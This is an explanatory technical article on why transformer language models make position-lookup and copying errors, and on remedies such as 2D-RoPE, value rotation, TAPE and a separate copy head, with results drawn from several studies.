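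### Finding the nth item in a short list

Much larger models also make lookup errors on short inputs. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 items and asked for the item at a given position, or the position of a given item. When asked for the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list, Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong letter in 27% of trials.

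On 20-item lists, Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, found the *n*-th item from the start in 83.9% of trials but the *n*-th from the end in 16.1%. Miscounting was not the reason for this gap, since the model gave the length of the lists correctly every time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model tags each item with a running count as it reads the list, which makes counting from the start easy. Counting from the end requires subtracting one position from another, which is hard under RoPE because RoPE does not encode position in the value vectors. They present this as speculation and did not vary the positional encoding.

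The four-letter example fits this explanation poorly. The list ended the prompt, so the second-to-last letter was always the same number of tokens before the answer. RoPE handles a fixed offset easily, though Anthropic does not publish the encoding it uses. A failure there suggests a problem with what the model learned in training rather than a limit of its encoding. Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion, since training on position questions raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on short Python list-indexing expressions from 32% to 71% with the encoding unchanged. Allowing up to 256 reasoning tokens also helped larger models, raising Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy on the list questions from 63% to 94%, but small models gained little.

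### Left and right, forward and backward

Models perform unevenly even on retrieval tasks that need only a content match. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave models a string and a query token from it, and asked for the token to the left or right of the query. When the query occurred more than once, they specified its first or last occurrence. They also tested copying a string forward and backward, with and without repeated tokens.

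Huang and colleagues' framework predicts success on longer inputs for all of these tasks except the two already described, finding the last occurrence and copying with repeated tokens. It predicts no difference between left and right or between forward and backward.

Veitsman and colleagues prompted pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with a few examples, using strings of 10 to 50 tokens. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 tokens.

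| Task | Predicted to work on longer inputs? | Pretrained models, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor of a unique query | Yes | Right better than left | Perfect both ways |
| Neighbor of the first occurrence | Yes | Poor, right better than left | Perfect both ways |
| Neighbor of the last occurrence | No | Poor, right better than left | Errors |
| Copying unique tokens | Yes | Forward better than backward | Perfect both ways |
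| Copying repeated tokens | No | Forward nearly perfect, backward worse | Errors |

Pretraining changed which tasks the models did well. They copied short strings with repeats almost perfectly, which is consistent with the theory because it concerns longer inputs. They did poorly on the first-occurrence task, even though it is learnable. Fine-tuning removed the difference between directions but not the failures on longer strings. Veitsman and colleagues report only the runs that reached zero training loss.

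Because GPT-2 uses learned absolute position vectors, Veitsman and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, some with absolute encodings and others with RoPE. The results were mostly the same. But when trained directly on copying unique tokens, the models with absolute encodings generalized perfectly to longer strings and the RoPE models did not. The RoPE models succeeded only when they were trained to retrieve one neighbor and then applied token by token. The cause is unknown.

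### Why forward is easier

Retrieving the token before a match takes the same number of layers as retrieving the token after it. In the sequence a b c a b, an induction head finds c because c's stored predecessor is b. To find what came before b, an anti-induction head, as Veitsman and colleagues call it, can look for the earlier b and output its stored predecessor, a. Both heads depend on the same previous-token head.

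When a phrase recurs in ordinary text, the next token is often the one that followed the phrase last time, but rarely the one that preceded it. Training therefore strongly favors induction heads, which copy the following token, over anti-induction heads, which copy the preceding one. Consistent with this, Veitsman and colleagues found that anti-induction heads were weaker in pretrained models. Removing induction heads ruined forward copying and left backward copying almost intact, while removing anti-induction heads did the reverse. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

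Scarce training examples may not be the whole explanation. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained RoPE models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short backward-copying examples of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in reverse. Anti-induction scores stayed near zero at every size, though forward-copying examples did strengthen induction heads. Sabry and Belz phased out the examples during training and measured the heads at the end, so the models may have learned the skill and then lost it.

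In copying, the distance back to the token being copied also depends on the direction. A forward copy goes back the same number of places at every step. A backward copy that starts right after a one-token separator goes back 1 place, then 3, then 5. An encoding based on distance therefore gives the model a steady signal for keeping its place in a forward copy, though none of these studies tested whether models use it.

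### Copying errors in more realistic text

To find out whether false matches cause copying errors, Veitsman and colleagues asked the Llama and Qwen models to copy paragraphs of scrambled Lorem Ipsum, a Latin-like filler text. Each paragraph was about 500 tokens long and repeated some sentences and words. The researchers then aligned each copy with the original to find where the errors began.

Almost every error began right after a token that appeared more than once in the paragraph, with different tokens following it. In one case, the original ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop, but "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the text. The model wrote "velit" instead of the full stop, then inserted most of another sentence. An induction head that matched too little context would produce this error.

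Random errors would fall fairly often on tokens with several continuations, because those tokens occur at least twice by definition. They would also have hit some tokens with only one continuation, which made up about 40 of the roughly 72 distinct tokens in a typical paragraph. The same prompts produced perfect copies of paragraphs from recent research papers, so the models could follow the instruction. These results are the best evidence from realistic text that context matching causes copying errors, but they are correlational because Veitsman and colleagues did not disable any heads in this test.

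A second test used histories from Git, a program that records changes to software as a list of commits, each with a random-looking code. The models had to list 10 to 25 commits either in the given order or in reverse. Llama 3 models were almost perfect in the given order and worse in reverse. Veitsman and colleagues left out the Qwen models because they could not do the reversal. Reversing the list requires finding the preceding commit, so it is a practical example of backward lookup, the weaker direction.

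### Studies that change only the encoding

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, compared two encodings on a task that combines content and distance. The model receives a string of about 20 characters, one character from that string and a shift. If the shift is −3, it must return the character three places to the left of the given one. A small transformer using RoPE averaged 11% accuracy over three runs. The same transformer reached 95% with PoPE, an encoding the researchers designed so that a token's content cannot alter a head's preferred distance.

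That is causal evidence that RoPE can make a retrieval task hard to learn. But the task is artificial, and the distance changes with the instruction rather than with the length of the text. The gain for language modeling was much smaller, with perplexity falling from 15.85 to 15.45 at 774 million parameters.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, studied longer and more varied retrieval tasks. They compared three models of 665 million parameters, which another group had trained on 100 billion tokens with the same settings:

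- RoPE in every layer
- RoPE in every layer, but with every other layer attending only to the last 128 tokens
- the same alternation, but with no positional encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text

To find out how each model retrieves information, researchers gave it a list of 20 objects in labeled boxes and asked which box held a certain object. They then replaced one of the model's internal vectors with the corresponding vector from a different prompt. They had built the prompts so that a model that looks up the place in the list would name a different box than a model that matches the object's name.

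| Measure, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens | RoPE in every layer | RoPE in every layer, half of them short-range | RoPE in short-range layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed list position | 17.6% | 19.4% | 10.0% |
| Answers that followed the object's name | 56.6% | 46.6% | 68.6% |
| Place in the list readable from internal vectors | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Average on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tests | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
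| Finding all values stored under one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Finding one of four keys with no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Finding one of four keys that share two of their four words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

Removing RoPE from the long-range layers nearly halved the use of list position, yet the resulting model did best overall on the long-text retrieval tests. Weak position lookup is therefore probably not the main cause of retrieval errors in long texts, and most of these tests must depend more on finding relevant content than on exact position. The model did worst at choosing between similar keys, as one would expect if it relies more on matching.

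The comparison does show what the encoding changed, since little else differed. The evidence linking the mechanism to the scores is weaker, because each design had only one training run, and Enouen and Galhotra measured the mechanism on the box task but the scores on other tasks. Removing RoPE from the long-range layers could have affected the scores in other ways, for example by making a content match equally strong at any distance.

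They also ran the box test and 28 similar tasks on 22 open models. Of the three retrieval methods they tested for, list position was the most common in all 13 models with RoPE in every layer and in none of the nine hybrids. The models differ in training data, size and design, so this is only a correlation. The result does show that RoPE models do not rely on matching alone. These models can use an item's rough place in a list of 20, even though they struggle to count exactly through thousands of identical tokens.

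### Long-text errors with other causes

Some failures on long inputs have little to do with position lookup. Suppose a document mentions that Maya cannot eat cheese, and the question is who should avoid milk. The question shares no key words with the sentence about Maya, so the model has to connect them by meaning. If it fails, the error is in content matching, and a more precise positional encoding would not fix it.

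A model may also retrieve a fact less reliably because of where the fact appears in the text. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that accuracy is lower when the answer is in the middle of a long text than when it is near the beginning or end. The questions in that test never refer to a position, so the model does not need position lookup to answer them. Its attention favors some parts of the text over others.

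Other benchmarks test several skills at once. In OpenAI's MRCR, a long conversation contains two, four or eight identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the third. It has to find the matching requests by content and then count them, so a low score does not show which step failed. The RoPE Profiler's rankings of retrieval tasks have a similar limitation.

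Ebrahimi and colleagues' method could help separate these causes. If an error disappears when the passage repeats the question's words, the model's matching was too weak. If it disappears only when each item has its own label and the question names that label, the model had trouble finding the item's position.

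## Which changes make copying reliable, and what do they cost?

The unique labels that Ebrahimi and colleagues inserted make position lookup unnecessary, but ordinary text does not have such a label beside every token. The alternative is to change the model without making it worse at other tasks. 2D-RoPE and value rotation make the source token easy to find by position. TAPE changes the position signal based on the text's content, and Copy-Paste Language Models keep RoPE but add a separate copying mechanism.

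### Copying on a grid

The researchers who tested frontier models on two-symbol strings also designed a remedy, 2D-RoPE, which gives every token two indices instead of one. The row index counts the line breaks before the token, and the column index counts the tokens before it on the same line. A line break is the last token of the row it ends.

In the copy template, the first delimiter token is a line break, so the copy starts on a new row. This is how the 8-token string from the first section looks when the model has copied four tokens:

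| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | A₁ | A₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B₁ |
| Row 1 | B₂ | B₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | | | | |

The model predicts the fifth copied token from the last token it has, the 0 in row 1, column 5. The token it needs is in row 0, column 6, which is one row up and one column to the right. In general, the *k*-th source token is in column *a* + *k* − 1, and the query that has to find it comes from column *b* + *k* − 3. Subtracting gives

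$$(a+k-1)-(b+k-3)=a-b+2,$$

which is 1 for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Unlike the one-dimensional offset *n* + *b* − 1, this does not depend on the length of the string. After the last copied token, the same step leads to the line break at the end of row 0, which can serve as the signal to stop.

To pass the two indices to attention, 2D-RoPE splits each head's queries and keys in half. It rotates one half by angles proportional to the row and the other by angles proportional to the column. With $r$ for rows and $c$ for columns, the score is

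$$s_{ij}=(q_i^{\mathrm{row}})^{\top}R^{\,r_j-r_i}k_j^{\mathrm{row}}+(q_i^{\mathrm{col}})^{\top}R^{\,c_j-c_i}k_j^{\mathrm{col}}.$$

A head can then copy the way a RoPE head attends to the previous token, by using the same query and key for every token and tuning them to a row difference of −1 and a column difference of +1.

The grid also has disadvantages. Each coordinate gets only half of the head's channels. Some fixed offsets now depend on line length, because the token five places back may be on the previous line, in a column that depends on how long that line is. The difference *a* − *b* + 2 stays constant only if the number of tokens that precede the string and the copy on their respective lines doesn't change. Copying a passage of several lines means going back as many rows as the passage has lines, so the row offset depends on the passage's length. The designers' tests don't measure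 this, because their binary strings contain no line breaks.

### What one layer can do with it

A single RoPE head cannot copy all short binary strings, but the 2D-RoPE paper proves that a one-layer transformer with its encoding can copy every binary string up to length $\rho^{d/12}$, where $\rho$ bounds the norm of the weights and $d$ is the dimension of the encoding. The template above needs a $d$ of at least 120. With $d=120$ and $\rho=15{,}000$, the limit is more than $10^{41}$ tokens. The paper's two-layer RoPE construction has a limit of $\rho^2/(1000\log\rho)$, which is about 23,000 tokens with the same $\rho$. Both figures describe particular constructions, so RoPE might do better with another one. The 2D-RoPE proof also draws the rotation speeds at random, whereas the trained models use a fixed series of speeds.

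Another theorem covers the weights with the lowest possible loss on strings up to length $L$ when the size of each weight is capped. If the cap is high enough, those weights also copy strings up to length $L^{\sqrt{d}/2}$, which is $10^{16}$ tokens for $L=100$ and $d=256$. The designers chose this kind of cap because earlier research links it to the solutions that AdamW, the training algorithm they used, tends to find. But the theorem does not establish that training reaches the lowest loss, and the designers describe the training process as an open question.

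Experiments with small models agree with the theory. After training on binary strings of up to 100 tokens, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE kept perfect accuracy on strings more than 1,000 times as long. Twelve-layer models gained less from 2D-RoPE, but they still generalized much better with it than with RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE or the RNoPE hybrid. The advantage may have shrunk because a deeper model has more ways to fit short strings, including context matching.

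### 2D-RoPE in pretrained language models

To test the encoding in language models, its designers pretrained models of 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text. They used the Qwen3 architecture and changed only the positional encoding, including a hybrid that alternates between RoPE and 2D-RoPE layers. They then fine-tuned every model on imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier RoPE results.

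The table shows exact-copy accuracy in percent on strings of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The general score is the average accuracy on eight benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and language understanding.

| Parameters, pretraining tokens | Encoding | General score | Imbalanced strings | Recursive-flip strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, 7B | RoPE | 41.4 | 97 / 15 / 0 / 0 | 14 / 8 / 0 / 0 |
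| | Hybrid | 41.2 | 100 / 58 / 0 / 0 | 97 / 92 / 35 / 0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 40.4 | 97 / 69 / 33 / 2 | 97 / 89 / 56 / 36 |
| 730M, 15B | RoPE | 44.0 | 97 / 11 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 8 / 1 / 0 |
| | Hybrid | 45.5 | 95 / 11 / 0 / 0 | 14 / 6 / 0 / 0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 45.2 | 99 / 75 / 13 / 0 | 93 / 77 / 46 / 11 |
| 1.4B, 28B | RoPE | 45.9 | 100 / 27 / 0 / 0 | 22 / 9 / 0 / 0 |
| | Hybrid | 47.2 | 100 / 74 / 4 / 0 | 100 / 98 / 55 / 6 |
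| | 2D-RoPE | 46.8 | 100 / 100 / 92 / 62 | 100 / 98 / 93 / 87 |
| 730M, 100B | RoPE | 46.0 | 100 / 29 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 9 / 1 / 2 |
| | Hybrid | 46.2 | 99 / 52 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 98 / 29 / 2 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 46.2 | 100 / 96 / 73 / 16 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |

The results at 1,000 tokens give the clearest evidence about repetition, because fine-tuning covered that length. RoPE models copied nearly all of the imbalanced strings but at most a quarter of the recursive-flip strings, which they had not trained on. 2D-RoPE models copied more than 90% of both. Since the data were the same, the encoding accounts for the difference.

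As strings got longer, 2D-RoPE's accuracy fell gradually, while RoPE's collapsed. On imbalanced strings of 2,000 tokens, RoPE's accuracy stayed between 4% and 31% across the three learning rates tried for fine-tuning. 2D-RoPE also became unreliable on longer strings, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 62% on imbalanced strings of 8,000 tokens.

The hybrid worked in three of the four configurations. In the fourth, a 730-million-parameter model pretrained on 15 billion tokens, it did no better than RoPE on either kind of string. It failed on long imbalanced strings at all three learning rates, so the cause is probably in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Half of the hybrid's layers still use RoPE, and fine-tuning may have built on the context matching those layers learned from web text.

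The designers' appendix conflicts with these results in two places. It lists the recursive-flip scores under different model sizes, which would mean the hybrid fails on those strings at 1.4 billion parameters. The table is more plausible, because in it the same model fails on both kinds of string. The appendix also lists 2D-RoPE at 74.5% instead of 100% on the longest recursive-flip strings in the last configuration.

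### The cost to general ability

The three encodings predicted ordinary text nearly equally well. On a web corpus not used in training, the 730-million-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens had a loss of 2.3808 nats with RoPE and with the hybrid, and 2.3876 with 2D-RoPE, a 0.7% higher perplexity. On the training data, 2D-RoPE had a lower loss than RoPE, 2.4943 compared with 2.5080.

The general scores do not clearly favor either encoding. 2D-RoPE scored a point lower than RoPE in the smallest model and 0.2 to 1.2 points higher in the others. But these scores were measured after the copying fine-tuning, which can erase some of what a model learned in pretraining. At the highest learning rate, the 1.4-billion-parameter RoPE model fell to 36.8, while the 2D-RoPE model kept 45.9. At the lowest rate, the RoPE model pretrained on 100 billion tokens scored 46.9 and its 2D-RoPE counterpart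 scored 46.3. So 2D-RoPE seems to reduce what a model loses during aggressive fine-tuning, and otherwise the differences are small.

In a more practical test, the designers fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter models to turn series of 50 to 150 sensor readings into Python lists. The 2D-RoPE model made no errors on series up to three times longer than those in training. The hybrid reached about the same length with lower accuracy, and RoPE generalized only a little. All the copying results come from models fine-tuned this way, so they don't show how well a 2D-RoPE model would copy after pretraining alone.

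### Removing the dependence on line breaks

When the designers replaced the line break between source and copy with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE largely lost its advantage on longer strings. In a text without line breaks, every token is in row 0, so half of each head's dimensions never rotate and the other half behave like ordinary RoPE.

Auto-2D-RoPE tries to solve this by learning where rows begin. At each layer, a linear projection of each token's internal vector produces two coefficients, which determine how the position changes at that token. For instance, multiplying the column by 0 resets it, as a line break would. The model gets each token's coordinates by applying all the changes in order from the start of the text. It can therefore learn to treat an asterisk as the end of a row.

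With the asterisk as separator, this variant still generalized to longer strings in a 350-million-parameter model. The variant is more complicated than 2D-RoPE because its positions depend on the text and the model must recompute them at every layer. The paper leaves scaling it up to practical pretraining for future work.

### Writing the position into the returned value

Guo and colleagues start from a different weakness of RoPE. When a RoPE head attends to a delimiter, the vector it brings back is the same at any distance. They use a technique that Jianlin Su, one of the inventors of RoPE, had proposed for rotating values. The head rotates each value backward according to its own position, and then rotates the result forward according to the position of the query:

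$$\mathrm{out}_t=R^{\,t}\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,R^{-j}v_j$$

If the head puts all its attention on an anchor at position $j$, the sum has only one term, and the output is $R^{\,t-j}v_j$, the anchor's value rotated by an angle proportional to the distance $t-j$.

In Guo and colleagues' design, each first-layer head has a rotation that repeats after a small prime number of tokens. A head with period 5 turns the value by 72 degrees per token, so the rotation depends only on the remainder when the distance is divided by 5. Several heads together can identify the distance because, by the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if no two periods share a factor, every distance below the product of the periods has its own combination of remainders.

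The periods 2, 3 and 5 have a product of 30. Dividing a distance of 17 by each period leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 2, and no other distance below 30 leaves the same three. The next distance that does is 47.

Copying then takes two layers:

1. Each token attends to the nearest anchor before it, which is the start marker for source tokens and the copy marker for copied tokens. The *k*-th source token and the *k*-th copied token therefore get the same remainders.
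2. The query from the last token turns its remainders one step forward and looks for the source token that has them.

Suppose the model has copied 16 tokens. The last one has the remainders 0, 1 and 1, so the next should have 1, 2 and 2, which are the remainders of the 17th source token. Each head adds $\cos(2\pi m/q)-1$ to the score, where $m$ is the difference between the remainders and $q$ is the period, so a match adds 0 and a mismatch lowers the score.

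| Distance from the start marker | Remainders for 2, 3 and 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 1, 2, 1 | −0.69 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 2 | −2 |
| 47 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 |

The marker that ends the source is one place past the last source token, so the same search finds it when the copy is complete, and the model stops. A model that has only local context fails at this step when the source is one letter repeated.

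This scheme works at low precision because the angles are few and far apart. Even with period 13, neighboring remainders are 28 degrees apart. It also covers a long range with few periods, since heads for the first eight primes, 2 to 19, distinguish about 9.7 million distances.

### Where value rotation stops working

Guo and colleagues trained a two-layer model whose four first-layer heads had periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. The second layer had no positional encoding. They simulated 8-bit arithmetic in the linear layers and trained on the same mixture of strings as in their tests of standard encodings, with up to 2,000 letters per string. The models in those tests had six layers and vectors twice as wide, but none averaged above 26% on single-letter strings near the training limit. The table gives the mean exact-copy accuracy of value rotation over three seeds.

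| String length | Random letters | Blocks of repeated letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,008 to 5,000 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 5,008 | 0.35% | 25.0% | 55.6% |
| 5,008 to 10,000 | Below 0.001% | Below 0.1% | 18.7% |

The product of the four periods is 5,005, and accuracy on random strings collapses at the first tested length beyond it. In a string of 5,008 letters, the letters at distances 1 and 5,006 have the same remainders, so the search can't tell them apart. A collapse at this point is strong evidence that the trained models look tokens up by their remainders. Accuracy on strings of one repeated letter holds up at longer lengths because confusing two identical letters does no harm. An error occurs only when the model confuses a letter with the end marker. At 5,008 letters, results ranged from 3% to 91% across the three seeds.

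As a control, Guo and colleagues applied the same periods to the queries and keys instead of the values and outputs. These models scored 0% at 2,000 letters on every kind of string, although they trained for longer. On single-letter strings they predicted every letter correctly but never the end marker. On random strings they got 5% of the letters right, when guessing would give about 4%, so they had not learned to copy.

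The control shows that where the rotation is applied matters in this small model, but it does not test ordinary RoPE, which has many slow channels besides the fast ones. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a different mechanism based on queries and keys could use the same remainders.

The task also makes copying considerably easier for value rotation. The text has one start marker and one copy marker, and the designer picks periods whose product exceeds the longest string. In an ordinary document, the passage to be copied may start in the middle of a sentence, and a head would first have to find a suitable anchor. Guo and colleagues did not train a language model, and they note that rotating values could affect tasks that rely on the meaning the values carry. They mention that another recent design, RoVE, combines the same rotation with ordinary RoPE and has been tested in language-modeling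 experiments.

### Positions that depend on the text

TAPE, the encoding that Zhu and colleagues tested on addition, changes the position signal from layer to layer. Each token starts with the rotation matrices that RoPE would give it. Write $e_i$ for one such matrix at position $i$. The score in the corresponding block of the head is

$$s_{ij}=q_i^{\top}\left(e_i e_j^{\top}\right)k_j,$$

and with the initial matrices $e_i e_j^{\top}$ is a rotation by an angle proportional to $i-j$, just as in RoPE. After attention, TAPE updates the matrices by averaging them with the same weights that the head used for the values:

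$$\tilde e_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,e_j$$

A small network then adjusts the result according to the token's content. A token that attends to a delimiter takes on some of the delimiter's position, which an ordinary RoPE head cannot return. In principle, copying by position requires this information. Shifting the whole input still changes nothing, so the encoding remains relative.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a fixed-depth transformer with TAPE can solve problems that standard fixed-depth transformers probably cannot. This theorem has little bearing on copying, which even very simple circuits can do.

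Their evidence from language models is broader than the evidence from addition. They pretrained models of about 155 million parameters on inputs of 1,024 tokens, then fine-tuned them on SCROLLS, a set of seven tasks with much longer texts, such as summarizing government reports. TAPE beat RoPE on all seven tasks and was the best of six encodings on five. They also extended the context of Meta's Llama 2 7B from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. On long books, perplexity was 7.06 with TAPE, compared with 8.00 for the best of three other ways of extending the context. With TAPE, the model also found a random passkey in a long document almost every time, at every length up to 8,192 tokens. Content matching can solve the passkey test because the sentence to find is distinctive, and none of these tasks requires copying a repetitive string exactly.

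TAPE needs about 14% more arithmetic operations than RoPE. Its attention layer took 23% longer per step when optimized and 2.7 times as long without that optimization.

### A separate head for copying

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) keeps the positional encoding unchanged and adds a second output head that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier position. The idea goes back to pointer networks, which fell out of use when transformers made them seem redundant.

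A transformer normally ends with an output layer that turns the last internal vector $h_t$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The copy head works alongside it. It forms a query from $h_t$, compares it with keys formed from the vectors at all the earlier positions and at the current one, and gets a weight for each of those positions. The weights of all positions that hold the same token are added together, which gives a second distribution, $p_{\mathrm{copy}}$. The final prediction mixes the two:

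$$p=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{vocab}}+\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{copy}},\qquad \lambda=c\,(1-s)$$

The output layer sets $c$, the probability of copying. The copy head sets $s$, the share of its weight that goes to a "sink" that stands for no position. Weight on the sink shifts the prediction back toward the output layer. If $c=0.8$ and $s=0.1$, the copy head's share of the mixture is $\lambda=c(1-s)=0.72$. If the copy head puts 90% of its remaining weight on positions that hold a 7 and the output layer gives 7 a probability of 20%, the mixture gives 7 a probability of about 70%.

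Godey and Artzi pretrained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without this head, on up to 200 billion tokens. Adding the head lowered perplexity in every configuration. At 135 million parameters with full attention, perplexity fell from 16.33 to 15.83, while the variation between seeds was about 0.03. The gain was larger for models whose layers can attend only to the last 256 tokens, because the copy head can reach the whole text. When these models had to find a 7-digit number in filler text of up to 64,000 tokens, the head raised accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%. With full attention, accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 54.8%.

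They also tested copying directly, with a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention and the copy head predicted the second occurrence almost perfectly at every length. The standard model got worse as the sequence got longer. At 1,024 tokens per occurrence, well within its training context, its loss was 13.8 nats per token, worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly. The models with the copy head used fewer induction heads, 4 instead of 13 to 15 on short sequences.

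### Is the encoding to blame after all?

Godey and Artzi trace the gain to the output layer. The training signal starts as 49,152 numbers, one for each token in their models' vocabulary, and has to pass back through a vector of 576 numbers in the smallest model. This loses more than 99% of the signal's magnitude. The copy head has one score per position instead of one per vocabulary token, so much less of its signal is lost, especially early in a text, where up to 85% gets through.

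Three experiments support this explanation. Stopping the copy head's training signal from reaching the rest of the model removed most of the benefit. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257, did not benefit from the copy head at all. On a task that only requires repeating one symbol, and so needs no position information, standard models reached only 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000, while models with the copy head solved it at every vocabulary size.

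A standard model can fail to copy random tokens even where context matching would work, and changing the output layer can fix this without replacing RoPE. Poor copying alone is therefore not evidence against RoPE. Studies that compare encodings only by how well large language models copy could confuse the effects of the output layer with those of the encoding.

But the output layer cannot explain why small models fail on repetitive strings. The models trained only on copying had vocabularies of a few dozen tokens at most and vectors of 512 to 1,536 numbers. According to Godey and Artzi, the loss of signal doesn't matter in such models, yet these models still failed on long or repetitive strings. In the pretraining comparison, 2D-RoPE also greatly improved copying of recursive-flip strings without any change to the output layer.

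The copy head probably would not replace a better encoding on such strings. Its scores compare content without a position term, so it can distinguish two identical passages only if earlier layers have marked them as different. Godey and Artzi's copying tests do not settle this, because they used random tokens or runs without an end.

### Scale of the evidence

| Change | Largest language model tested | Tested on exact copying of repetitive text? | Measured cost |
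|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-RoPE | 1.4 billion parameters, 28 billion tokens | Yes, after fine-tuning on copying | Perplexity 0.7% higher on new text |
| Auto-2D-RoPE | 350 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | Copying with a different separator | Not reported |
| Value rotation | None, only a two-layer copying model | Yes | Not reported |
| TAPE | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned only | Not in the main experiments | 14% more operations, attention 23% slower |
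| Copy head | 1.7 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | No | Training 3% slower, decoding 1–4% slower |

The copy head seems to slow training less as models get larger. Godey and Artzi measured the speed of untrained models with 9 and 30 billion parameters and found that the copy head slowed training by less than 1%. No comparable measurement exists for 2D-RoPE on large models, and its results on long strings varied considerably between configurations.

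Another drawback is that some changes may require pretraining a new model. Zhu and colleagues could add TAPE to a finished model because RoPE is a special case of it. They set the new weights so that Llama 2 initially behaved exactly as before, then trained only those weights and one linear layer per block. The comparisons for 2D-RoPE and the copy head all began with pretraining from scratch. This may be unavoidable for the copy head, since Godey and Artzi argue that adding it later cannot fully make up for the training signal the model missed.
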